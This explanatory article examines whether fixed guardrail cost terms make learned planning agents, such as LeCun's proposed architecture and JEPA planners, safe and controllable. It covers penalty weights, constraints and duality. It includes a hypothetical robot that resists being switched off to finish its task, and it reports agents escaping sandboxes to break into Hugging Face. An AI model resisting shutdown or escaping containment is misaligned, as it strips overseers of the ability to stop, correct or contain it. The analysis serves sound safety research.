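# Guardrail costs in planning agents: can objective terms make a learned planner safe and controllable?

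## How a planning agent chooses actions by minimising a cost

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts the results of different courses of action and carries out the one with the best predicted result. It has four parts. Perception turns sensor readings, such as camera images, into a *state*, a set of numbers that describes the current situation. A *world model*, a function trained on recorded data, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *cost* gives each predicted state a number, low for situations the designers want and high for those they don't want. The *planner* searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost.

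Engineers have long controlled machines in this way, using hand-derived models of motion. Learned world models extend the method to settings that are hard to describe in equations, such as a cluttered table filmed by one camera. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2022, has made such planning the core of a proposed design for general-purpose AI. The design came to include fixed "guardrail" terms in the cost, which are high for predicted states that the designers judge unsafe. LeCun claims that these terms help to make an agent safe and controllable by construction. How much they can do depends on how the agent uses the cost to choose its actions.

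### The objective and the search

The planner ranks action sequences by a single number, $J$:

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,C_{\text{task}}(s_t, g) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,G_i(s_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. Perception supplies the first state, $s_0$, and the world model $f$ computes every later state $s_t$ from the one before it. The task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far a state is from the goal $g$; many systems count it only at the last step. Each of the $k$ functions $G_i$ is a guardrail cost, near zero for safe states and high for unsafe ones, and the positive weight $w_i$ sets how heavily guardrail $i$ counts. Every state after $s_0$ is a prediction, so the plan with the lowest $J$ is the best plan only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

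A planner can rarely try every possible action sequence, but it can search for a good one in several ways. Gradient descent starts from one sequence and repeatedly computes how a small change in each action would change $J$, then adjusts all the actions to lower it. Sampling methods draw many random sequences, score them, and draw the next batch close to the best ones. Tree search branches on each available action at each step and abandons branches that seem likely to have a high cost. Gradient descent suits smooth costs. A guardrail cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot comes within half a metre of a person is flat on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Designers must then use either a graded cost or another search method.

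### One planning cycle

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of hot coffee to a table four metres away, and a person is standing close to the direct route. The robot plans ten steps of half a second each. Its task cost is the distance in metres between the cup and the table at the last step. Its only guardrail cost is 1 for each predicted state in which the cup is less than half a metre from the person, and 0 for any other state. The guardrail cost has a weight of 5.

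The cycle begins with a camera image, in which perception locates the cup, the person and the table. The planner proposes action sequences, and the world model predicts ten states for each, including the person's position. Three of these sequences might score as follows.

| Candidate plan | Distance left at the end | Predicted states too close to the person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the person | 0 m | 3 | 0 + 5 × 3 = 15 |
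| Curve around the person | 1.5 m | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stand still | 4 m | 0 | 4 |

The planner chooses the curve, though with a weight of 0.4 it would have chosen the straight route, at a cost of 1.2. The robot carries out only the first half-second of the curve and then takes a new image. The person has stepped back, into the path of the curve. The planner searches again from this new state, finds that the straight route is now clear, and sends the robot that way.

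This procedure is called *model predictive control* (MPC). The agent plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans again. Frequent replanning corrects many prediction errors before they add up, but it cannot correct an error that causes harm during the first action.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) builds an agent around this cycle from six modules. Besides perception, the world model and the cost, the agent has an *actor*, which plans by proposing action sequences and improving them; a *short-term memory*, which stores states with their costs; and a *configurator*, which adjusts all the other modules to the task. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that the key difference from classical MPC is that the world model is learned. They also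 contrast the design with reinforcement learning, where an agent finds out how good an action was by taking it. In LeCun's design the cost function is known, so the agent can compute an action's cost in advance.

The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* uses hard-wired terms to measure the agent's immediate "discomfort". LeCun requires these terms to be immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". For a robot, he lists force overloads, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, but also drives to stand up, explore and seek human company. The other part, the *critic*, is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns by taking a past state from the short-term memory and adjusting its parameters until its output matches the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. A cup that tilts slightly causes no discomfort yet, but a critic trained on past spills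 would give that state a high cost. The planner can then account for distant results without running the world model that far ahead.

The total cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum of the terms in both halves:

$$C(s) = \sum_{i} u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_{j} v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The $IC_i$ are the fixed intrinsic terms and the $TC_j$ are the trainable ones. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. An intrinsic term is "immutable" only in the sense that training cannot change what it measures. The configurator can still change how much the term counts, and a weight near zero would switch it off. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists building and training the configurator among the parts still to be worked out.

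The agent does not choose every action by minimising the cost. Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so the paper describes a faster mode in which a *policy*, a network that maps a state directly to an action, responds without prediction or search. The agent trains this policy to imitate the actions that planning produced earlier. In this mode, the cost terms affect the agent's actions only indirectly, through whatever caution the policy has learned by imitation.

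At first, safety was not a separate part of the cost. Meta AI listed "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" under intrinsic cost, along with damage to the agent. LeCun's slides for *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022) show only "hard-wired drives and behaviors" there. His Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), separates a *task objective*, which measures the distance to the goal, from a *guardrail objective*, which consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory. This is right for the coffee example, because a spill halfway is harmful even if the cup arrives.

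The lecture extends this method in two ways. When the world model can predict several possible outcomes for one plan, the planner can score the plan by its average outcome or, more cautiously, by its worst. When planning runs on several levels, from "go to the airport" down to single movements, guardrail costs apply at each level.

### Prediction in a latent state

In the coffee example the state was a short list of positions, but a camera delivers an image. LeCun and his collaborators argue against having a world model predict future images pixel by pixel, though this is possible in principle. The future of a scene is only partly predictable, and Dawid and LeCun explain that a model trained to make a single prediction learns the average of all the possible images, which is a blur. Computing a probability for every possible image instead is not feasible. Pixel prediction also requires modelling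 details that are irrelevant to the decision. Meta AI gives the example of a driver, who may need to anticipate the cars nearby but can ignore the exact position of each leaf along the road.

Their alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into an array of numbers, the *latent state*. A second network, the predictor, computes the next latent state from the current one and the action. Planning needs no images after the first. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that, without a precaution during training, the encoder and predictor can "collapse" and give different observations the same latent state, which makes prediction easy but useless.

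To put a guardrail on the distance between a cup and a person, designers must first build a function that estimates it from the latent state, because no entry in that state is labelled with the distance. The encoder may also have dropped the information this function needs. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a stack of JEPA models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. One test environment had four rooms, an agent, and a distractor that moved on its own and occasionally jumped to a random place. The researchers then trained small networks to estimate both positions from the latent states. The agent's position was easy to recover at every level, but the distractor's became harder to recover at higher levels.

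A person walking through a robot's workspace is rather like that distractor. The lowest level kept the detail, and datasets of robots handling objects showed little of this loss, so the effect depends on the environment. Still, a guardrail cost at a high level can respond only to what that level represents.

### What current latent planners minimise

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC runs this method on real robot arms. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. An operator sets the task with a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a plan is

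$$\lVert \hat z_{T} - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan, $z_g$ is the latent state of the photograph, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two. Each latent state holds about 360,000 numbers.

The planner minimises this distance with the cross-entropy method. In each of ten rounds, it samples 800 candidate actions from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the lowest cost, and moves and narrows the distribution to fit them. Planning one action takes 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, the same kind of planner took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos also works in a compressed space and is a much larger model, so this is not a clean comparison of latent prediction with pixel prediction. In two laboratories that were absent from the training data, robot arms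 controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC reached a target position in every trial. They picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but succeeded in only 25% at the simpler task of grasping the box. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task.

The cost contains no guardrail term. The closest thing to one is a limit of about 13 cm on the movement in each action, which applies whatever the plan's cost. Assran and colleagues imposed it because larger actions were rare in the training data and the predictions for them were less reliable.

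Newer systems keep the same kind of objective. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, again state it as the distance between the final predicted state and a goal image. They scaled the predictor up to 8 billion parameters and trained it on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed around an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. In H-JEPA, Zhang and colleagues use the squared distance to the goal at the top level and to subgoals at the levels below, and search by gradient descent. On a simulated maze, three levels of planning raised success from 18% to 73%. LeCun is a co-author of that paper, and its hierarchy resembles the one in his 2024 lecture, but its stated objective does not include the guardrails he attached to each level in the lecture. AMI Labs, a company that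 lists LeCun on its team and shares in the H-JEPA work, describes its systems as planning "subject to safety guardrails". Because these papers test prediction and task success, the omission does not refute the proposal, but their results are not evidence that guardrail costs work.

A goal distance does not make a planner cautious. It scores only the end of a plan, so in a plan of several steps, moving a cup over someone's arm on the way adds nothing to the cost. It also weights all parts of the image equally. The cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), for instance, starts as a plain average over all 256 patches of the image, in which a patch showing a hand counts no more than a patch of bare table.

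Latent distance can be a poor measure even of progress. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) examines LeWM, a small JEPA world model, and finds that straight-line latent distance tracks real progress only near the goal. Further away, some states seem close to the goal but are not, and the planner gets stuck in them. When the researchers instead measured distance along chains of neighbouring states from the training data, success on the most distant goals rose from 27% to 95% in one simulated task and from 81% to 100% in another. Hu and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a latent state can accurately record an object's position and orientation even though both barely affect the distance. A guardrail cost that measured danger as closeness to known bad latent states would probably have the same faults, so it might not penalise a hazard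 until the predicted state was very close to it.

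## The claim that guardrail costs make a planner safe by construction

Current latent planners minimise little more than a distance to a goal, so the case for guardrail costs is still based on the design rather than on results. LeCun has made that case in lectures, interviews and online posts, in wording that ranges from cautious to absolute.

### What LeCun and AMI Labs claim

At Harvard in 2024, LeCun ended his argument for "objective-driven" AI, agents that plan by minimising a cost, with the claim that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction". The phrase means that safety follows from how the agent computes its actions. He contrasted this with fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on examples of good behaviour, and called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025 and, according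 to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, added that large language models depend on fine-tuning. He considers those models uncontrollable, partly because he expects their errors to build up with every word they produce.

In July 2025, in a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he went further than his Harvard claim that guardrails could make an agent safe, and said that future systems would be unable to disobey them. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), "by construction, they will have to abide by those guardrails", and such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

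The words "subject to" also change the mathematics from that in the Harvard slides, where guardrails are terms in the cost. In optimisation, "subject to" normally introduces a hard constraint, which a plan must meet however good it is otherwise. LeCun uses the two descriptions interchangeably, though they can lead to different plans. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* also uses "subject to" but does not explain how the guardrails enter the planning. The company wants to use its systems in fields including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

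LeCun has also given examples of guardrails. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, urged researchers to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" (quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*). The two guardrails he put first were submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simple rules, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared all of these guardrails to the instincts evolution has built into animals.

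### What LeCun concedes

Two entries in the Harvard lecture's list of "Problems to Solve" bear directly on guardrails. One is planning with inaccurate world models, where the difficulty is preventing bad plans in "uncertain parts of the space". The other is learning the cost modules. LeCun suggests doing this by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost from recorded behaviour by assigning low cost to whatever the recordings contain. He does not specify whether guardrail costs would be learned. If they were, they would depend on whose behaviour was recorded and how well the training worked.

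He also told Thompson that the architecture would be safe by construction. But he said that designing or training guardrails that rule out dangerous actions was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. In an interview on AIPressRoom, he called building drives into AI systems "the only way to make them controllable and safe", and said of the architecture that "we don't have any demonstration of it".

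These concessions do not contradict the claim if "by construction" covers only the step from the guardrails to the actions. On that reading, LeCun claims that an agent with the right guardrails will obey them, which is much weaker than claiming that the agent will be safe. He leaves finding the right guardrails to later work.

His method for the later work is empirical. In the slides, he proposes solving the alignment problem, getting AI systems to do what people intend, "Through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", which are closed environments that isolate the software being tested. He adds that people have long designed objectives for "human and superhuman entities" by making laws.

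Finding bad guardrails by trial and error means letting them fail, so the sandbox must contain the agent when they do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The agents were not the kind of planner he proposes, so the break-in is no evidence against guardrail costs. But it is a reason to doubt that developers can rely on the containment his testing method needs.

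### Three grades of assurance

People who call a machine safe may be promising very different things. The most they can promise is a *guarantee about the real world*. If $x_t$ is the real state of the world at time $t$ and $H$ is the set of harmful states, this guarantee is

$$x_t \notin H \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Nobody can prove that a planner is safe from the agent's software alone, because safety also depends on the floor, the motors, the camera and the people in the room. Any proof has to assume something about them.

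A *guarantee relative to a model and a specification* is easier to obtain. The specification is the formal statement of what counts as safe, here the guardrail costs $G_i$, each with a limit $\varepsilon_i$. The guarantee covers the states $\hat s_t$ that the world model predicts:

$$G_i(\hat s_t) \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every guardrail } i \text{ and every } t.$$

For the coffee robot described earlier, this would mean that no predicted state puts the cup within half a metre of the person. A computer can check that exactly, but the check would not cover a second person the camera missed, or a child who pulls the cup off the table after the robot has left.

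The third grade is a *measured failure rate*. Testers run the agent many times and count the harmful outcomes, with no need to understand how it works. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any true failure rate above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good when $n$ is large. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, and V-JEPA 2-AC's 20 successes in 20 reaching trials are compatible with a rate as high as 14%. These figures apply only to conditions like those of the test.

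The comparison LeCun offered Thompson belongs to the third grade, although "safe by construction" sounds like a guarantee. LeCun said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner is to blow up, and he credited decades of reliability work for the low risk in jetliners. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass careful tests and get government approval. Both of LeCun's answers rely on a record of performance, which planners with guardrail costs do not have yet. Testing alone would build that record slowly, since showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

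### Safe, steerable and correctable

LeCun usually mentions safety and control together, as in "controllable and safe". Control has two parts, and an agent can have either without being safe.

An agent is *safe* if it does not cause harm. It is *steerable* if it pursues the task that people assign, and *correctable* if it does not resist being stopped or having its objective changed. A coffee robot that never moves is safe in most situations, but it is not steerable. A robot that takes the shortest route to the table is steerable, but it is unsafe if it scalds someone on the way. A third robot delivers every cup without touching anyone, then rolls away when a person reaches for its off switch. It is safe and steerable up to that moment, but it is not correctable, because it resists being switched off in order to finish delivering the coffee.

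LeCun's statements are mostly about steering AI systems. At Harvard he argued that the systems are "steerable & controllable" because they "must satisfy objectives". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects people to remain the boss of AI systems that are better than they are at research, because people will still tell the systems what to work on. Giving an agent a task does not ensure that it will accept a new one halfway through. In a public debate in 2019, LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed on a separate question, whether a cost-minimising agent would accept being switched off.

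LeCun's own account of the 2026 incidents shows why steering an agent is not enough to make it safe. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. If he is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were steerable, and the harm came from what they did to carry out the task.

### The argument in six premises

Six premises are needed to get from guardrail costs to an agent that is safe and controllable:

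1. Every action the agent takes comes from the minimisation of the cost.
2. The chosen plan respects the guardrail terms.
3. Respecting them over the planning horizon leaves safe options afterwards.
4. The world model's predictions are right for the chosen plan.
5. The guardrail cost is high wherever there is real harm.
6. People can stop the agent and change its terms.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the planner, and together they would give a guarantee relative to the model and the specification for as long as the agent runs. Premise 4 ties the predicted states to the real ones and premise 5 ties the guardrail cost to harm, so adding both would extend the guarantee to the real world. Premise 6 makes the agent correctable. Steering needs only premise 1 and a task cost that measures the assigned task, provided the guardrails leave some way to do it.

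If premise 1 is false, some actions reach the motors without any guardrail scoring them. The architecture in LeCun (2022) allows this in its faster mode, where the policy acts without planning. The policy can also supply a first guess for the planner to improve, which is compatible with the premise because the minimisation still produces the action. Designers will probably still face pressure to skip the search. *LePlanner* (2026), for example, proposes an "amortized" controller for world models, in which a trained network takes over work that the planner would otherwise repeat for every decision.

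If premise 2 is false, the agent can carry out a plan even when the world model correctly predicts that it will violate a guardrail. The coffee robot would have done this with a guardrail weight of 0.4. It can also happen with a heavy weight if a safe plan exists but the search fails to find it.

A failure of premise 3 takes longer to appear. Suppose a loaded cart rolls down a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second. It needs 12 metres to stop, and it plans five seconds, or 10 metres, ahead. When a person is standing 11 metres away, the plan to keep rolling contains no collision. Half a second later, the person is 10 metres away and every available plan ends in a collision. The cart satisfied its guardrail at each step until no safe action was left.

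Premise 4 must hold for the specific plan the agent carries out, so a world model that is accurate on average may not satisfy it. It also requires perception to get the starting state right. If the premise is false, the guardrail scores a future that will not happen, and the real one may be harmful. LeCun wants agents to enter this situation on purpose at times. He told Manyika that when a system is uncertain about the outcome of an action, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. His example is an infant dropping toys from a highchair, where a wrong prediction does little damage. An agent that explored this way in a chemical plant would need some other protection, because its guardrail costs would depend on the predictions it was trying to correct.

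Premise 5 fails when a harmful state has a low guardrail cost, even if the prediction is perfect and the planner works correctly. The premise doesn't require harmless states to have a low cost. A guardrail that gives them a high cost makes the agent overcautious, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Some of LeCun's examples are much harder to specify correctly than others. Designers can compute the distance between a knife and a person from their positions, but there is no comparable measurement for empathy or submission to humans. The fixed part of the cost may also leave out some social rules. Dawid and LeCun assign the influence of culture, norms and other people to the critic, which further training can change.

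If premise 6 is false, people cannot fix any of the other failures once they find them, so they cannot improve the guardrails by trial and error. The premise also means that LeCun's "immutable" guardrails can be immutable only to the agent. An agent that could edit them could lower its cost without behaving any better, but the designers must be able to rewrite them, as legislatures amend laws that turn out badly. The agent therefore has to let people change the terms it is minimising, even when the change has a higher cost under its current cost function.

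## Penalties, constraints and when a guardrail term decides the plan

Premise 2 is that the chosen plan respects the guardrail terms. When those terms are added to the task cost, the planner breaks a guardrail whenever doing so lowers the task cost by more than it raises the guardrail cost. Whether that happens depends on the guardrail's weight, its shape and the task, as the example of a vehicle choosing a single speed shows.

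### A speed limit as a penalty

The vehicle's task cost is $(v-10)^2$, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second, so without a guardrail it drives at 10. The speed limit is 6. Suppose the designers add a *penalty*, a safety term that other terms can outweigh, of $\lambda(v-6)^2$ for speeds above the limit. In that range the total cost is

$$J(v) = (v-10)^2 + \lambda(v-6)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the speed the planner chooses:

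$$v = \frac{10+6\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A weight of 1 gives a speed of 8, a weight of 9 gives 6.4, and a weight of 99 gives 6.04. No weight gives exactly 6, because a quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the limit. Driving at 6.01 instead of 6 lowers the task cost by about 0.08 and adds only $0.0001\lambda$ in penalty.

A linear penalty, $\lambda(v-6)$, has the same slope, $\lambda$, everywhere above the limit. At a speed of 6, the task cost falls at a rate of 8 per extra metre per second. If $\lambda$ is below 8, the penalty doesn't offset this fall, and the planner chooses $v = 10 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 8 or more, the planner chooses exactly 6. The number 8 is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the speed limit, the rate at which the lowest achievable task cost would fall as the limit is raised.

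The coffee robot's guardrail took a third form, a fixed penalty for each unsafe state. A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for any speed above 6 has no effect on the plan until $\lambda$ exceeds 16, because without the penalty the vehicle's objective is 16 lower at speed 10 than at speed 6.

| Penalty above the limit | Speed at weight 1 | Speed at weight 9 | Speed at weight 99 | Weight that holds the limit |
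|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 8 | 6.4 | 6.04 | No finite weight |
| Linear | 9.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 or more |
| Fixed charge | 10 | 10 | 6 | More than 16 |

A linear penalty of 10 is therefore more than enough to hold the limit. But with the same penalty, doubling the weight of the task cost yields a speed of 7.5 metres per second, and keeping the original weights but requesting 20 metres per second instead of 10 yields 15. A fixed guardrail weight is not safe for every task the agent may be given, and in LeCun's design people assign the tasks after the designers have built the guardrails.

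### How heavy a guardrail has to be

The linear penalty is an example of an *exact penalty*, one that gives the same answer as a hard constraint at a finite weight. Let $f(x)$ be the task cost of plan $x$, and let the plan meet guardrail $i$ when $g_i(x) \le 0$. The penalised problem is

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \rho \sum_i \max\big(0,\, g_i(x)\big).$$

Suppose $f$ and every $g_i$ are convex, meaning their graphs curve upwards and have no separate valleys. Suppose also that the best plan meeting the guardrails, $x^*$, has Lagrange multipliers $\lambda_i^*$. Then any weight $\rho$ larger than the largest multiplier gives the same solutions as the hard constraints.

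The proof uses convexity, which ensures that $f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i^* g_i(x) \ge f(x^*)$ for every plan $x$. Replacing each $g_i$ with $\max(0, g_i)$ and each $\lambda_i^*$ with $\rho$ never lowers the left side, and raises it for any plan that breaks a guardrail. Every such plan therefore has a higher penalized objective than $x^*$.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) applied this theory to model predictive control in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. The multiplier changes with the state, because the same limit raises the task cost more in some states than in others. The weight has to exceed the largest multiplier in any state the controller will meet. Engineers can look for such a weight when they have a known model and one task cost, but the designers of a general-purpose agent have no complete list of its tasks.

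Learned world models are rarely convex, and then the multipliers are not enough. What the planner needs is a weight that beats every violating plan:

$$\rho > \frac{f(x^*) - f(x)}{\sum_i \max(0, g_i(x))} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that breaks a guardrail.}$$

The right side is the task cost a plan saves per unit of violation. For the vehicle it equals $14 - v$, which is below 8 for speeds above the limit. For the coffee robot, the straight route saved 1.5 metres but passed through three unsafe states, so the weight had to exceed 1.5/3 = 0.5, which is why 5 worked and 0.4 did not.

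*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* uses an example to show that a large linear penalty term can be detrimental. With learned guardrail costs, a large weight also multiplies the estimator's errors. If the estimator returns 0.001 instead of 0 for a harmless state, a weight of one million adds a penalty of 1,000 to that state. The planner then prioritizes avoiding the estimator's errors and may never do the task.

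Designers could instead cap the task cost. If the total task cost of every possible plan lies between 0 and $M$, a fixed penalty above $M$ for any violation outweighs any difference in task cost. This would make a fixed weight reliable, but only if the cap applies to every task that people or the configurator can set. The cap also prevents the planner from using task cost to choose between two plans whose uncapped costs both exceed $M$.

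### What a lower bound on the cost does

In a tweet quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun*, LeCun made fun of people who fear that a machine built to maximise utility will "inevitably diverge". He answered that engineers build machines that minimise costs, and "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero."

The bound limits how much a planner can gain by breaking a guardrail. Breaking it can lower the task cost by at most the entire task cost of the best safe plan, which is 16 for the vehicle. If the utility had no upper limit, the gain would have no such limit either. But the limit on the gain varies by task, and the bound doesn't keep it below the guardrail's weight.

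The bound also does not settle what happens when two terms conflict. With a quadratic penalty of weight 9, the vehicle's total cost is 16 at the limit and 14.4 at a speed of 6.4. No speed brings both terms to zero, so the planner exceeds the limit slightly to lower the total. The forum post makes the general objection that some desirable outcomes require trade-offs, so their costs never reach zero. It adds that the usual arguments for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, then apply to costs just as they do to utilities. Negating a cost gives a utility with the same best plan.

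### Fixed weights when the trade-off is not convex

Some guardrail costs apply even within the limit. A trained critic that grades danger on a continuous scale, for example, adds some cost to nearly every state. For the vehicle, the equivalent is a cost of $cv$ at every speed, which gives $v = 10 - c/2$. Only $c = 8$ gives a speed of 6. A weight of 7 gives 6.5, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 10 slows the vehicle to 5.

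In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise this kind of fixed weighted sum as a way to train neural networks that have to meet a requirement. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations. Their main counterexample is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the right answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is 0.87. Minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$ never gives this answer, whatever the weight $c$. Any $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the constraint, and any $c$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the constraint but raises the objective to 1. At $c = 1$, the two wrong answers tie.

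A penalty on violations alone does solve this problem, but its weight must exceed 1.73 for the best safe plan to beat every violating plan. That is about three times the Lagrange multiplier at the best safe plan, which is 0.58. The multiplier describes only small departures from that plan, and here the competing violating plan is far from it. A planner with several separate routes to its goal may face the same problem, so a guardrail tuned against small violations can still leave a large violation scoring better than the best safe plan.

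Ramirez and colleagues also compared fixed weights with a method that adjusts the weight during training. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The average was between about 50% and 54% with the 14 smallest weights, and 75% or more with the six largest. The adaptive method uses a step size instead of a fixed weight, and it reached the target with 15 of the same 20 values. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the requirement by the smallest margin. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

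In another task, which required a network with at least half of its parameters set to zero, finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven complete training runs. A constrained method can find one in a single run. Adjusting the penalty weights during training added about 5% to the running time in the first experiment and less than 2% in the second.

Both experiments involve training a network rather than choosing a plan, so they do not measure how often a planner breaks its guardrails. They are better evidence about tuning. Someone who lowers a penalty weight to improve performance may not notice that this also relaxes a safety requirement, but raising a speed limit from 6 to 7 is plainly a change to the rule. Ramirez and colleagues still consider penalties appropriate for preferences that people are willing to trade off.

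### Fixing the limit and adjusting the weight

Researchers often express such limits in a *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent acts repeatedly, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

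Here $J^R$ is the expected total reward and $J^C$ the expected total cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less.

The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a single run can still be unsafe. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. An agent that crosses the unsafe bridge once in a hundred trips satisfies the constraint.

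A *Lagrangian method* finds the right weight automatically. It adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, finds the best policy for that multiplier, and then raises $\lambda$ if the policy exceeds the limit or lowers it if the policy has room to spare. For the vehicle, the update could be

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + (v - 6)\big).$$

The multiplier starts at zero and rises through 4, 6 and 7 towards 8, while the speed falls from 10 through 8, 7 and 6.5 towards 6. If the task weight doubles, the multiplier settles at 16 and the speed still settles at 6, so the designers only have to set the limit. The vehicle exceeds the limit until the multiplier settles, so it should adjust the multiplier in a simulator or inside its world model. Developers have used the same method to impose safety thresholds when training language models.

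Whether a multiplier can replace the constraint depends on the *duality gap*, which is the best value with a well-chosen multiplier minus the best value under the constraint itself. The gap is never negative. Paternain and colleagues proved that it is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every constraint with some margin, and the agent can use any policy, including random ones.

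The proof avoids the problem's non-convexity in the policy by describing each policy by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by some policy. Total reward and total cost are both linear in the frequencies, so the problem becomes linear.

The conditions exclude some cases that matter for guardrails. If the cost is never negative and its limit is exactly zero, as in "never hit a person", no policy can keep the cost strictly below the limit, so the theorem does not apply. The gap may still be zero for other reasons. If a neural network represents the policy, the gap can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies the error by 100. Paternain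 and colleagues also point out that most networks in use output only an average action, sometimes with a spread, and so cannot represent every random policy.

Uncertainty about the world can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the agent knows only a range for a transition probability. The gap in this example is nonzero, and it vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. An agent whose guardrail must hold under every plausible version of its world model could face the same problem.

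Even a gap of zero does not ensure that a fixed weight produces the right behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it has to move to a region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base.

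Suppose time at the base earns 1 point and time in either region earns $w$ points. If $w$ is above 1, the agent does best by staying in one region. If $w$ is below 1, it does best by returning to base every second step, so it spends only half its time in the regions instead of the required two thirds. If $w$ is exactly 1, every route earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one. Giving the two regions different weights only makes the agent favour one of them.

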